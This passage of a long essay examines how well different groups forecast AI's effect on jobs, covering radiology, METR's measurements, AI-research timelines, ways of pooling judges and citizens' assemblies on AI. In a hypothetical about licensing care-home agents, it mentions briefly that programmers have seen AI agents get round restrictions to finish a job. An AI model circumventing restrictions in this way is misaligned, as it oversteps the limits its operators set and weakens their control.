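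Ten years later, demand for radiologists has risen by 26% and nearly all of them use AI daily, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026). *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) puts their average salary at $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. That is a different job, but the shortage also suggests strong demand for scans. All three sources are press articles rather than labour-market studies, but they agree on the direction. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his job predictions were wrong.

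He was less wrong about the technology. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, prioritise urgent scans and sometimes suggest a diagnosis. But Wu argues that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss difficult cases with surgeons, take tissue samples and take responsibility for their reports.

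Demand for radiologists can grow even if AI takes over much of the work of reading scans. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and AI halves the time it takes to read each one. The work per scan then falls by 30%. If faster and cheaper reading leads doctors to order 50% more scans, hospitals need 5% more of radiologists' time than before (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). A person could predict AI's ability perfectly and still get the employment forecast wrong by leaving out the extra scans.

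Following the advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists in 2025, because an American who started medical school in 2016 could have finished radiology training by about then.

Writers may cite Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology so often because it failed. AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake, as when they predicted that AI would take decades longer than it did to solve a famous mathematical problem. The radiologists who dismissed Hinton's forecast may not have understood AI any better than he understood radiology, and some may have been defending their profession and been right by luck.

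### Knowing the technology, the job and the ways forecasts fail

Hinton knew the technology but not the work radiologists do. The developers in METR's study knew their jobs thoroughly and most had used AI, but they had never systematically timed themselves with and without it, so nothing had corrected their impressions of how it affected their speed. The superforecasters knew how forecasts fail, and in particular that dramatic changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect. That knowledge helped them forecast hydrogen but misled them about AI.

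A small survey suggests which disagreements technical knowledge could settle. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters how likely it was that progress in AI would become three times as fast during some two-year period before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The survey then asked both groups to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

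The specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would follow. For four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the specialists' median forecasts were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. The groups were too small to give precise estimates, but the result resembles the disagreement among economists, who also differed mostly over what advanced AI would do to the economy. AI experts' technical knowledge gives them no obvious advantage on such questions.

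### Is software a preview or an exception?

Shumer's warning to lawyers and accountants assumes that their work will go through what programming has already gone through. If he is right, programmers' experience is valuable to everyone, because it shows other workers their own future. A simple version of this view is:

success in another field at time t = success in software at time t − L

Here L is the lag. On the preview view, L should stay roughly constant or shrink as companies build products for other fields and workers learn to use them. On the other view, programming is an exception because of the advantages described earlier, such as being able to have a computer check the code. Fields without these advantages would improve more slowly, and L would grow every year.

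Benchmarks give a rough measure of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best model at the end of 2024 solved 71.7% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best score on OSWorld, which tests simple computer work such as duplicating a slide, was 24.5%. A year later, the best OSWorld score was 72.6%, so this kind of office work was about a year behind programming. The gap had also shrunk from 47 points to eight, because the best programming score rose only to 80.9%. The preview view predicts this pattern, but equal scores on the two tests may not be equally hard to reach, and the programming test was near its ceiling. A computer can check the work on both tests, so the scores are weak evidence about work that a computer can't check.

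Mathematics has the same limitation. Karpathy dated the first coding agents that basically worked to December 2025, and OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture the following May. Both views predict that mathematics would follow programming this soon, because mathematicians can check proofs with a computer.

Lags in use vary far more between occupations. In the quarterly figures from Bick, Blandin and Deming, managers were about four months behind computer and mathematical workers in mid-2026, while construction workers were still well below the level computer workers had reached 18 months earlier.

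The evidence on uncheckable work is mixed. AI's rapid progress on freelance animation and architecture projects supports the preview view, while reviewers' rejection of its open-ended research papers supports the exception. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models get more impressive at the rate optimists about AI progress predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI adds revenue as a possible counterexample, since the three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8 times in 2025, but that total doesn't show how much came from programmers.

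Programming looks like a fairly good preview of how AI will affect work that people do on a computer and can easily check, but a poor guide to nursing or construction. It may also preview the drawbacks for similar computer work. The developers in Faros AI's records produced more code but then spent much more time reviewing it, and an accountant whose AI drafts the accounts may also spend much more time checking them.

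### A forecast that rests mainly on one company

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a much earlier date for AI that can take over AI research. This means AI researchers so good that a company would prefer them, on their own, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The contributors also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

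The most important source for Lifland and colleagues was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74.

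The factor of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. With 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives AI a factor of only 1.3. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR found the redacted evidence open to several interpretations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

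Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model, but also the measurement. Suppose that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI's contribution really were 1.7 or more, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Someone who started at 4% should then go up to:

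(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Someone who started at 15% because they already distrusted the model should go up to 51%. Lifland and colleagues' main calculation instead treats METR's estimate as correct, keeping only the model runs that match it, and gives a median date of February 2027. Their simpler methods, which project recent trends forward, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But one of these uses Anthropic's own figures on automation, and another uses people's reports of how much AI speeds them up. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt such reports. The methods therefore support one another less than you would expect from their number.

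The group has erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted for 2025, a figure later revised to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later. The group deserves credit for publishing forecasts precise enough to grade, and for grading them. But going from faster research at one AI company to a forecast about all white-collar work also requires assuming that other work will follow the same path as software, which METR's assessment didn't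 test.

### How many judges is a hundred programmers?

Averaging the forecasts of a hundred programmers probably removes less error than averaging a hundred independent forecasts, where individual mistakes would mostly cancel out. Programmers use similar tools for similar work and read the same posts about it, so when one is too optimistic, the others probably are too.

Suppose that each of n judges makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation c. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. For k independent judges it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

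k = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With n = 100 and c = 0.3, the hundred programmers count as 100/30.7, or about three, independent judges. Asking a million programmers would hardly help, because k can never exceed 1/c, which is 3.3 here. The value 0.3 is an assumption, but even at 0.1 the hundred programmers would count as only about nine independent judges.

Sampling across occupations helps because it reduces the correlation. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between people in the same occupation.

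| Panel of 100 people | Correlation between occupations | Number of independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 programmers | – | 3.3 |
| 10 people from each of 10 occupations | 0 | 27 |
| 10 people from each of 10 occupations | 0.1 | 7.9 |

The last row is the more realistic, because people in every occupation hear some of the same news.

The formula assumes that all the judges are equally good, but some people in a mixed panel may know almost nothing about the question, and their answers can add more error than their independence removes. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. The tournament's AI experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved on the four tests and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%, so no weighted average of the two can exceed 24.6%. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts did improve accuracy overall,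 by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that these medians beat a simple continuation of the trend.

### Asking about named tasks

Asking about named tasks would also help, because it would remove the kind of disagreement the programmer and the nurse had. The organiser can check the answers later, and can combine them into an estimate for a whole occupation by weighting each task by the time it takes.

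Superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, compared with 2030 from AI experts and 2033 from the public. This doesn't necessarily mean that superforecasters expect AI to do their job soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them thought an early win would mean little, because the test compares AI with a human score from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and gives AI systems new attempts every two weeks. If each of 50 attempts had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the objections came from the respondents' own written explanations.

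People who compile lists of tasks also leave out the ones they don't know about. A list by someone who thought that radiologists only read scans would have led to Hinton's forecast. The organiser needs people from the occupation to write the list, even if others help to judge the tasks.

### Giving more weight to people who have been right

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights judges by their measured accuracy. Before the real questions, the organiser asks test questions whose answers the judges don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each test question, a judge gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure 50% of the time and above the high figure 5% of the time.

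Suppose that Ewa and Farid each answer 20 such questions. The table shows where the true answers fell.

| Where the true answer fell | Perfect judge | Ewa | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Farid's ranges were too narrow, since eight answers fell outside them when only two should have. Cooke's method measures the mismatch as:

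D = 2N × the sum, over the four rows, of s × ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the judge's share of answers in a given row, and p is the perfect judge's share. A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom then gives the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated judge would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is 0.97 for Ewa, whose D is 0.22, and 0.005 for Farid, whose D is 13.0.

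The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrower ranges, so that judges can't score well by always giving very wide ones. It usually gives no weight to judges whose calibration score is below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, Ewa's opinion would count and Farid's wouldn't, whatever their occupations.

Cooke's weights only help if the practice questions resemble the real ones. Epoch AI's forecasters would have earned high weights for their benchmark forecasts, but their revenue forecasts would have been misleading. Short-run accuracy may give no guidance on distant questions. In the tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks, so it couldn't show which side to believe. The weights also don't correct for shared evidence. If ten programmers get the practice questions right for the same reason, all ten receive high weights, and all ten will be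 wrong if that reason stops holding.

An organiser could instead keep all the judges and correct a group's known bias. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) adjusts experts' political forecasts for their measured pessimism. It is hard to know which way to adjust forecasts about AI. The tournament's experts underestimated AI and overestimated carbon capture, while the AI Futures Project first overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. Correcting the project's forecasts in early 2026 for its 2025 overestimate would have moved them further from METR's estimate for November.

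## Can public deliberation narrow the gap between occupations?

Cooke's method keeps the judges apart and combines their answers with a formula. A public deliberation brings people together first, so a nurse can question a programmer about AI before either gives a final answer. In a *citizens' assembly*, a few dozen ordinary people meet for several days and write recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, usually a few hundred people answer the same survey before and after discussing the issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its aim as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think with enough time and resources to consider an issue properly.

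Several public deliberation exercises have dealt with AI since 2022. Those described below have no published results by occupation, so they give only indirect evidence on whether deliberation narrows the gap between occupations.

### Forty people in Switzerland

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held in November 2025. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. Most members had jobs, but occupation was not one of the criteria.

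The lottery could only choose among people who had volunteered. About nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and the organisers think the technical subject may have put off people who didn't feel familiar with AI. An assembly meant to correct outdated impressions would especially need those people to take part.

On the first weekend, members compared how they already used AI, heard a lecture on how it works, and met other experts and two members of parliament. On the second, they chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a new federal office for AI and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. By the end, members on average viewed AI more favourably. This change in attitude doesn't show that they thought AI was more capable.

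The members noted in the report's preamble that they deliberated without using AI. A member who had last tried a chatbot in 2023 could therefore have spent four days discussing AI without seeing what a current system does, although the lecture may have brought them partly up to date.

### What changed in the deliberative polls

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a poll about AI glasses and other wearable devices that it ran with Meta in the same month. The participants were a representative sample of 319 Americans. They received briefing materials that defined the main terms, described the technology's uses and limits, and gave arguments for and against each proposal. They met in small groups by video, using software that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet people to talk, and helped each group write questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

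| Participants who ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| thought AI had a positive impact on their lives | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| thought AI glasses would be valuable for learning skills in office jobs | 44.9% | 54.5% |
| thought the same about hands-on jobs, such as construction | 42.6% | 50.0% |
| thought AI glasses would help them do what they need to do at work | 39.9% | 35.8% |
| correctly described frontier AI | 51.2% | 78.7% |
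| knew what kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants came to think more highly of AI glasses for other people's occupations, but not for their own work. Similarly, workers often expect AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own, though helping someone learn a skill differs from helping them do a job. Part of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. Among those who gave a view on office jobs, the share who thought the glasses valuable rose only from 52% to 58%, about half the increase in the table.

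Participants in the poll learned more about what the terms meant than about how the technology works. More than half spent no time using AI for work or school, and the poll did little to change that. Before the event they could question a chatbot, but it answered only from the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concluded that first-hand experience with the devices would help people understand the devices' capabilities.

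A control group also answered both surveys without taking part. The report compares the two groups' views only at the start, so it doesn't establish how much of the participants' later change was due to the event. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives clearer evidence from a Norwegian experiment with 207 people, recruited from a random sample of 24,001. In the experiment, 118 people deliberated before the second survey and 89 served as controls. On a seven-point scale, support for using AI in three kinds of government decision, such as parole, rose by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 points more among those who deliberated than among the controls. But the events took place in 2022, before ChatGPT, and 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample.

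Participants may also accept AI for a task without thinking it has become better at that task. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents in which 503 people from the United States and India were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters. They were more open to it if a person had to approve the final action. Someone can want to require approval because she thinks AI makes mistakes, or because she thinks a person should be responsible for the decision however good AI is.

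### Moving together or moving closer

Deliberation can raise the average opinion of AI without bringing occupations closer to agreement. If 40% of teachers and 20% of electricians think AI can write a good lesson plan, and deliberation raises both figures by ten points, the two groups are still 20 points apart. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of deliberation, which moves everyone in parallel, from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom.

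The Stanford poll on AI glasses gives mixed evidence. People from cities, suburbs and rural areas differed significantly on ten proposals before the poll and on only two afterwards. Differences by education increased, from one proposal to seven. That increase may not mean much, because the least educated group had only about 14 people and no two education groups differed significantly when compared directly. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is still unclear how far such changes vary between demographic groups.

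Evidence from political parties is more encouraging. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analysed a national experiment with more than 500 registered voters. *DeliberationBench* cites it as evidence that deliberation can bring opposing sides much closer on complicated policies, though not on issues that are mainly about identity. Whether AI can do a lawyer's work is a complicated factual question, but for some lawyers it may also be about identity.

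### Four programmers or thirty

People in computer and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of US employment but made up about 30% of respondents in Anthropic's survey of Claude users. The table compares an assembly of 100 workers drawn at random with one of 100 people drawn from a sample like Anthropic's. In both, the organisers randomly seat the members at ten tables of ten.

| | 100 random workers | 100 Claude users |
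|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical workers | 4 | 30 |
| Managers | 7 | 23 |
| Chance that a given table has no computer or mathematical worker | 65% | 2% |
| Independent judges that the computer and mathematical workers are worth | 2.1 | 3.1 |

A small assembly is more likely to leave out an occupation by chance. If 40 workers were drawn at random, there would be about a 20% chance that none of them was a computer or mathematical worker.

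The random assembly would still know something about AI, since about 45 of its members would use generative AI for their jobs, though only about 16 would do so every day. Members might hear from a receptionist who isn't allowed to put guests' details into a chatbot, and from a roofer who has no use for one. But members at most tables would probably not hear a detailed account of what happens when someone leaves a coding agent to work alone for four hours. If one programmer did describe it, the others might dismiss the story as enthusiasm, or give it too much weight because nobody else at the table could question it.

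The Claude users would describe AI agents very well, including how the agents fail on long jobs. They would hear little from drivers, cooks or building workers, and nothing from anyone who tried AI once and gave up. They might also mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right, even though it comes partly from having used the same product.

The last row of the table uses the earlier formula for judges who share information, again assuming a correlation of 0.3 within an occupation. Increasing the number of computer workers from four to thirty adds the equivalent of only about one independent judge, and takes up 26 seats that people from other occupations could have filled. An organiser who wants to know more about coding agents would do better to invite two or three programmers with different experiences as witnesses.

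Another option is to seat extra programmers and then weight their answers. Suppose that 20 of the 100 members are programmers, and that 15 of them and 24 of the other 80 think AI can handle a certain task. The raw result is 39%. With programmers weighted back to 4%, it is:

0.04 × 75% + 0.96 × 30% = 31.8%

Weighting adjusts how much each participant's answer counts, but it can't remove the influence participants had on each other during the discussion. Some of the 24 may have changed their minds because every table had two programmers.

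### What discussion can and can't settle

Current experience can correct an outdated impression, but it won't always bring two people's answers closer together. In the earlier example, AI can do 70% of the programmer's tasks and 20% of the nurse's. Suppose both have old information. He last used a coding agent in autumn 2025 and thinks AI can do 40% of his work. She has tried only a free chatbot and thinks it can do 10% of hers. After trying a current system on their own tasks, they correct their estimates to 70% and 20%, which widens the gap between them from 30 points to 50.

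The exercise is better judged by how much the two agree about one specific task, such as the discharge summary, after seeing the same attempts at it and a doctor's verdict on them. Judged by the gap between them, it would count as a failure.

The word "AI" can refer to different technologies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado. The poll was about algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI. A participant who left with a low opinion of AI in the workplace might not have been thinking of chatbots.

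Discussion is also a good way to bring out the parts of a job that outsiders don't see. A translator who thinks AI could do 70% of a receptionist's work may lower her estimate when the receptionist explains how she decides where to put wedding parties. The receptionist may then learn from another participant that AI is quite good at seating plans. In experiments where people only read an expert's figure, they could not argue with it or add what they knew.

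Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A law firm partner who could save on salaries and an associate who could lose hers will still have those interests after four days of talks, although others can ask about them and discount what the two say. Random selection helps because most members have no stake in any one profession. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* quotes an account of a local assembly whose members, with no budget or institutional position to protect, could ask questions that practitioners sometimes avoid.

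Balancing an assembly by occupation guarantees seats to people who may be judging their own work, which slightly reduces the advantage of having outsiders judge it. One remedy is to have lawyers, for example, explain what a good contract needs and let the other members judge how well AI meets that standard.

### Letting members try it

The deliberation could include a demonstration. Two weeks beforehand, each member would send in a task from their work. A technician would run it on a current AI system, and someone from the same occupation would mark the results without knowing whether AI or a person had produced them. The members would then try similar tasks on the system themselves, to see how much the results depend on their instructions.

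Marking three AI attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $26,000, at the $86 in expert time that a review cost in GDPval. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a nurse would have to use invented patient records instead of real ones, and these may be tidier. The demonstration also couldn't include physical tasks such as changing a dressing, so the organiser would need to report those separately. Otherwise, people who watched AI do a day of paperwork successfully could conclude that it can do most of nursing.

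### Who chooses the examples?

An organiser can steer members using only true examples. Suppose AI succeeds at 12 of 20 tasks and there is time to show five. A sponsor who wants members to be impressed can show five successes, and a union that wants the opposite can show five failures. If the organiser draws the five at random, the chance of five successes is about 5%, and the chance of five failures is less than 0.5%. The organiser should draw the tasks before anyone knows the results, and should also show members the overall score of 12 out of 20, since even a random sample of five can mislead.

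Participants became more positive about AI's effect on their lives in all ten national samples in Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Meta sells AI and may have tilted the briefings, but balanced information could also make people more favourable, for example by calming exaggerated fears. The Norwegian results, which didn't depend on an AI company's product, make the second explanation a little more plausible. Events outside the forums also outweighed the effect of deliberation. The American sample in 2025 was less positive after deliberating (47.2%) than the 2023 sample had been beforehand (49.8%).

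The Swiss assembly also had a sponsor with an interest in the outcome. The EPFL AI Center helped pay for it and supplied the speaker for the opening lecture, and one of the assembly's proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example. This doesn't prove that EPFL steered the members. In the questionnaire beforehand, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The organisers left the design and running of the assembly to a separate association, and members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

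Such ratings help check the atmosphere of a discussion, but they can't show whether a relevant fact was left out. In the Stanford poll on AI glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, so some participants do notice pressure. A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was fair.

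Other safeguards give people besides the organisers a say in what members hear. An advisory committee vetted Stanford's briefings on AI glasses, and academics and civil society groups vetted those for the forum on AI agents. In Norway, each discussion group voted on which questions to put to the experts, and the moderator asked the most popular ones. Such a vote makes it harder for organisers to avoid an awkward subject, provided members know enough to ask about it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence from the companies would matter because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, as Malkin and Alnemr document.

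Fixed questions are another way to steer the outcome. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that participants in a deliberative poll can choose only among options someone else has defined. The Swiss members largely avoided this problem by writing their own proposals, but without a fixed list of tasks, nobody could measure whether they had come to agree about AI's abilities. An organiser could fix the survey questions in advance and still let members add tasks to the list.

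The organiser could also test the briefing directly by asking an enthusiast and a sceptic to write one each, then giving each participant one of the two at random. If both halves finished with similar views, the choice of briefing probably hadn't mattered much. With 319 people, though, the test could miss a difference of about 11 percentage points, or a larger one because members of the same group influence one another.

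Deliberation affects only the people who attend. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that press and broadcast coverage could carry the participants' reasons to everyone else. A receptionist who reads that 100 strangers now rate AI more highly has little reason to change her mind, but she might try AI again if another receptionist showed her which of their tasks it did well and which it got wrong.

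## Whose judgment of AI should count in policy?

Imagine a government proposes a licence for any AI agent that works unattended in a care home, for example by ordering medicines or changing the staff rota. Programmers want the law within months, because they have seen agents get round restrictions to finish a job. Care workers see no need for it, because the AI they know tidies their shift notes, and they expect a licence to add paperwork.

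The minister has three separate questions to answer: who knows what these agents can do, who will be affected by having or not having the law, and who has the right to decide. Programmers know the most about agents, though not about care homes at night. Residents and care workers will feel most of the effects, but neither this nor the programmers' knowledge determines who should decide.

AI company employees have already made a request like the programmers'. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories, who include senior executives, asked the US government in July to help build tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree among themselves.

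Knowing AI well doesn't by itself make people want more rules. In the Public Record survey, Anthropic found that 74% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. The daily users were much less likely to want to slow or stop AI development. They aren't an occupational group, but their answers suggest that the programmers' demand for a law depends on their values as well as their knowledge. Similarly, economists and the public expect the same economic growth but favour different policies.

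### Should the best informed decide?

Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* for a moderate *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, in which only citizens with enough political competence may vote. He draws an analogy to juries. A jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant wrongs him even if he is guilty, because it forces a serious decision on him without taking care. Voters also force serious decisions on people, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to have competent people make those decisions competently.

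Brennan's principle covers how people decide as well as who they are, so a panel of brilliant engineers would fail it if they never asked how care homes order medicines. The principle therefore gives the programmers less support than it might seem to.

Someone must also write the test of competence, and their choice of questions largely determines the result. Brennan has general political competence in mind, but suppose the government tested voters on this one bill, in an electorate of 100 programmers and 300 care workers. If the test is about AI, and 60% of the programmers and 20% of the care workers pass, 60 of each may vote, and the programmers' share of the votes rises from 25% to 50%. If the test is about care homes, and 10% of the programmers and 80% of the care workers pass, the programmers' share falls from 25% to 4%.

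Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), makes a related objection to John Stuart Mill's milder proposal to give every citizen a vote and educated citizens more than one. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely. But he argues that the educated part of a population may not, because its members may share other traits, such as class or racial biases, that cancel the benefit. Programmers may likewise share a bias, such as the belief that most problems have a software solution.

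Estlund's other objection applies even if the programmers are right. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006) quotes him saying that his morally wise mother might make better decisions than economists, and that this would give her no right to rule either. A patient chooses a surgeon, but Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people have never consented to their government's authority. He therefore thinks political power needs grounds that every reasonable citizen could accept. A care worker can reasonably doubt that programmers know what is good for a care home.

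Brennan replied in a comment on Econlib (2011) that he claims incompetence is a reason to deny someone power over others, not that expertise gives anyone power. He accepts that restricted voting also fails Estlund's test of general acceptability, but considers it less unjust than letting incompetent people vote. The economist Bryan Caplan, also on Cato Unbound, found "because I know best" a better answer than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement.

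*Authority and Expertise* raises the more practical difficulty that obeying experts helps only if people can identify them and understand their advice more easily than they can judge the matter themselves. Different citizens also have reason to trust different experts, so no expert gains general authority. The care workers would face this problem if they tried to defer to AI scientists, because the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure AI.

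Estlund's argument is a convincing reason not to give programmers extra votes on the licence. It still allows the minister to give extra weight to programmers' evidence about AI agents, provided she asks care workers about care.

### The case for including everyone

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who wants an independent citizens' assembly on AI, has long argued that a group with many ways of thinking about a problem often decides better than a group of individually cleverer people who think alike. Part of the argument rests on an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

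(error of the average)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each person's distance from the group's average)²

The last term measures how much the group disagrees. Suppose agents can handle 50% of a care home's administrative tasks. Two programmers guess 70% and 80%, and two care workers guess 20% and 30%. The programmers' average is 25 points too high. All four guesses average 50%, even though the care workers' guesses are no more accurate than the programmers'.

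But if the true figure is 80%, the programmers' average is five points too low and the average of all four is 30 points too low. Including the care workers helps when they err in the opposite direction from the programmers, and nobody can know in advance whether they will. Landemore also expects people to improve their judgments by exchanging reasons, and the care workers could explain which tasks the programmers had overlooked.

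Aristotle made a similar case against rule by a wise few. In Estlund's illustration, the best candidate in a college entrance test would score higher by working with the next best few. But Estlund points out that this doesn't establish a right to vote, because the wise could listen to everyone and then keep the vote to themselves. Diversity therefore gives the minister a reason to hear the care workers, but the minister would need another reason to let them decide.

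The principle that everyone affected should have a say offers one. It also gives the residents, whom neither group represents, a strong claim to a say. Some of them have dementia and would need someone to speak for them. Brennan objects that a vote gives people a say over others as well as themselves, and that nobody has a basic right to run other people's lives.

The principle is also hard to apply to AI because who is affected depends on what AI can do, which is in dispute. If an agent can only change the rota, the law affects one care home's staff and residents, but if an attacker could use the agent to get into a pharmacy's computers, it also affects everyone who buys medicine there. The minister needs at least a rough idea of what the agent can do before she can decide whom to consult.

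In the reverse case, care workers want an urgent ban on software that uses sensor data to decide how many staff a night shift needs. Programmers see no need for a ban, because the software predicts falls well in tests. They may be right about its accuracy but not know what happens when two residents fall at once. Brennan's principle would favour people who understand night shifts, and the people affected would again include residents and their families. Estlund's question applies to the care workers too, because knowing how night shifts work doesn't give them the authority to decide policy.

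### How an occupational gap damages legitimacy

Brennan calls a decision legitimate when the government may rightly enforce it, and says it has authority when people have a duty to obey it. In everyday use, a legitimate decision is also one that people accept, even if they opposed it. The gap between occupations in how they judge AI's capability threatens legitimacy in both senses.

One danger is that a law rests on a view of AI that most citizens don't recognise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search". A care worker who thinks of AI this way may see a law on runaway agents as a favour to the companies that can afford the licence. Mill himself wrote that anyone with superior influence should have it on grounds that others can understand.

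It is unclear how wide this gap is, since Sacher and colleagues found that the public and Anthropic's staff give similar answers about what AI can do today and disagree mostly about 2030. A government that legislates for 2030 should therefore present its case as a forecast and say how sure it is, instead of telling people that they have overlooked what AI can already do.

The opposite danger is a law based on the majority's outdated view of AI. Voters who last tried a free chatbot two years ago may reject safeguards for agents because they don't believe agents can do much. They may also ban a useful tool for mistakes it no longer makes. Such a law would have majority support, but programmers and hospital managers who knew what current AI can do would be tempted to work around it.

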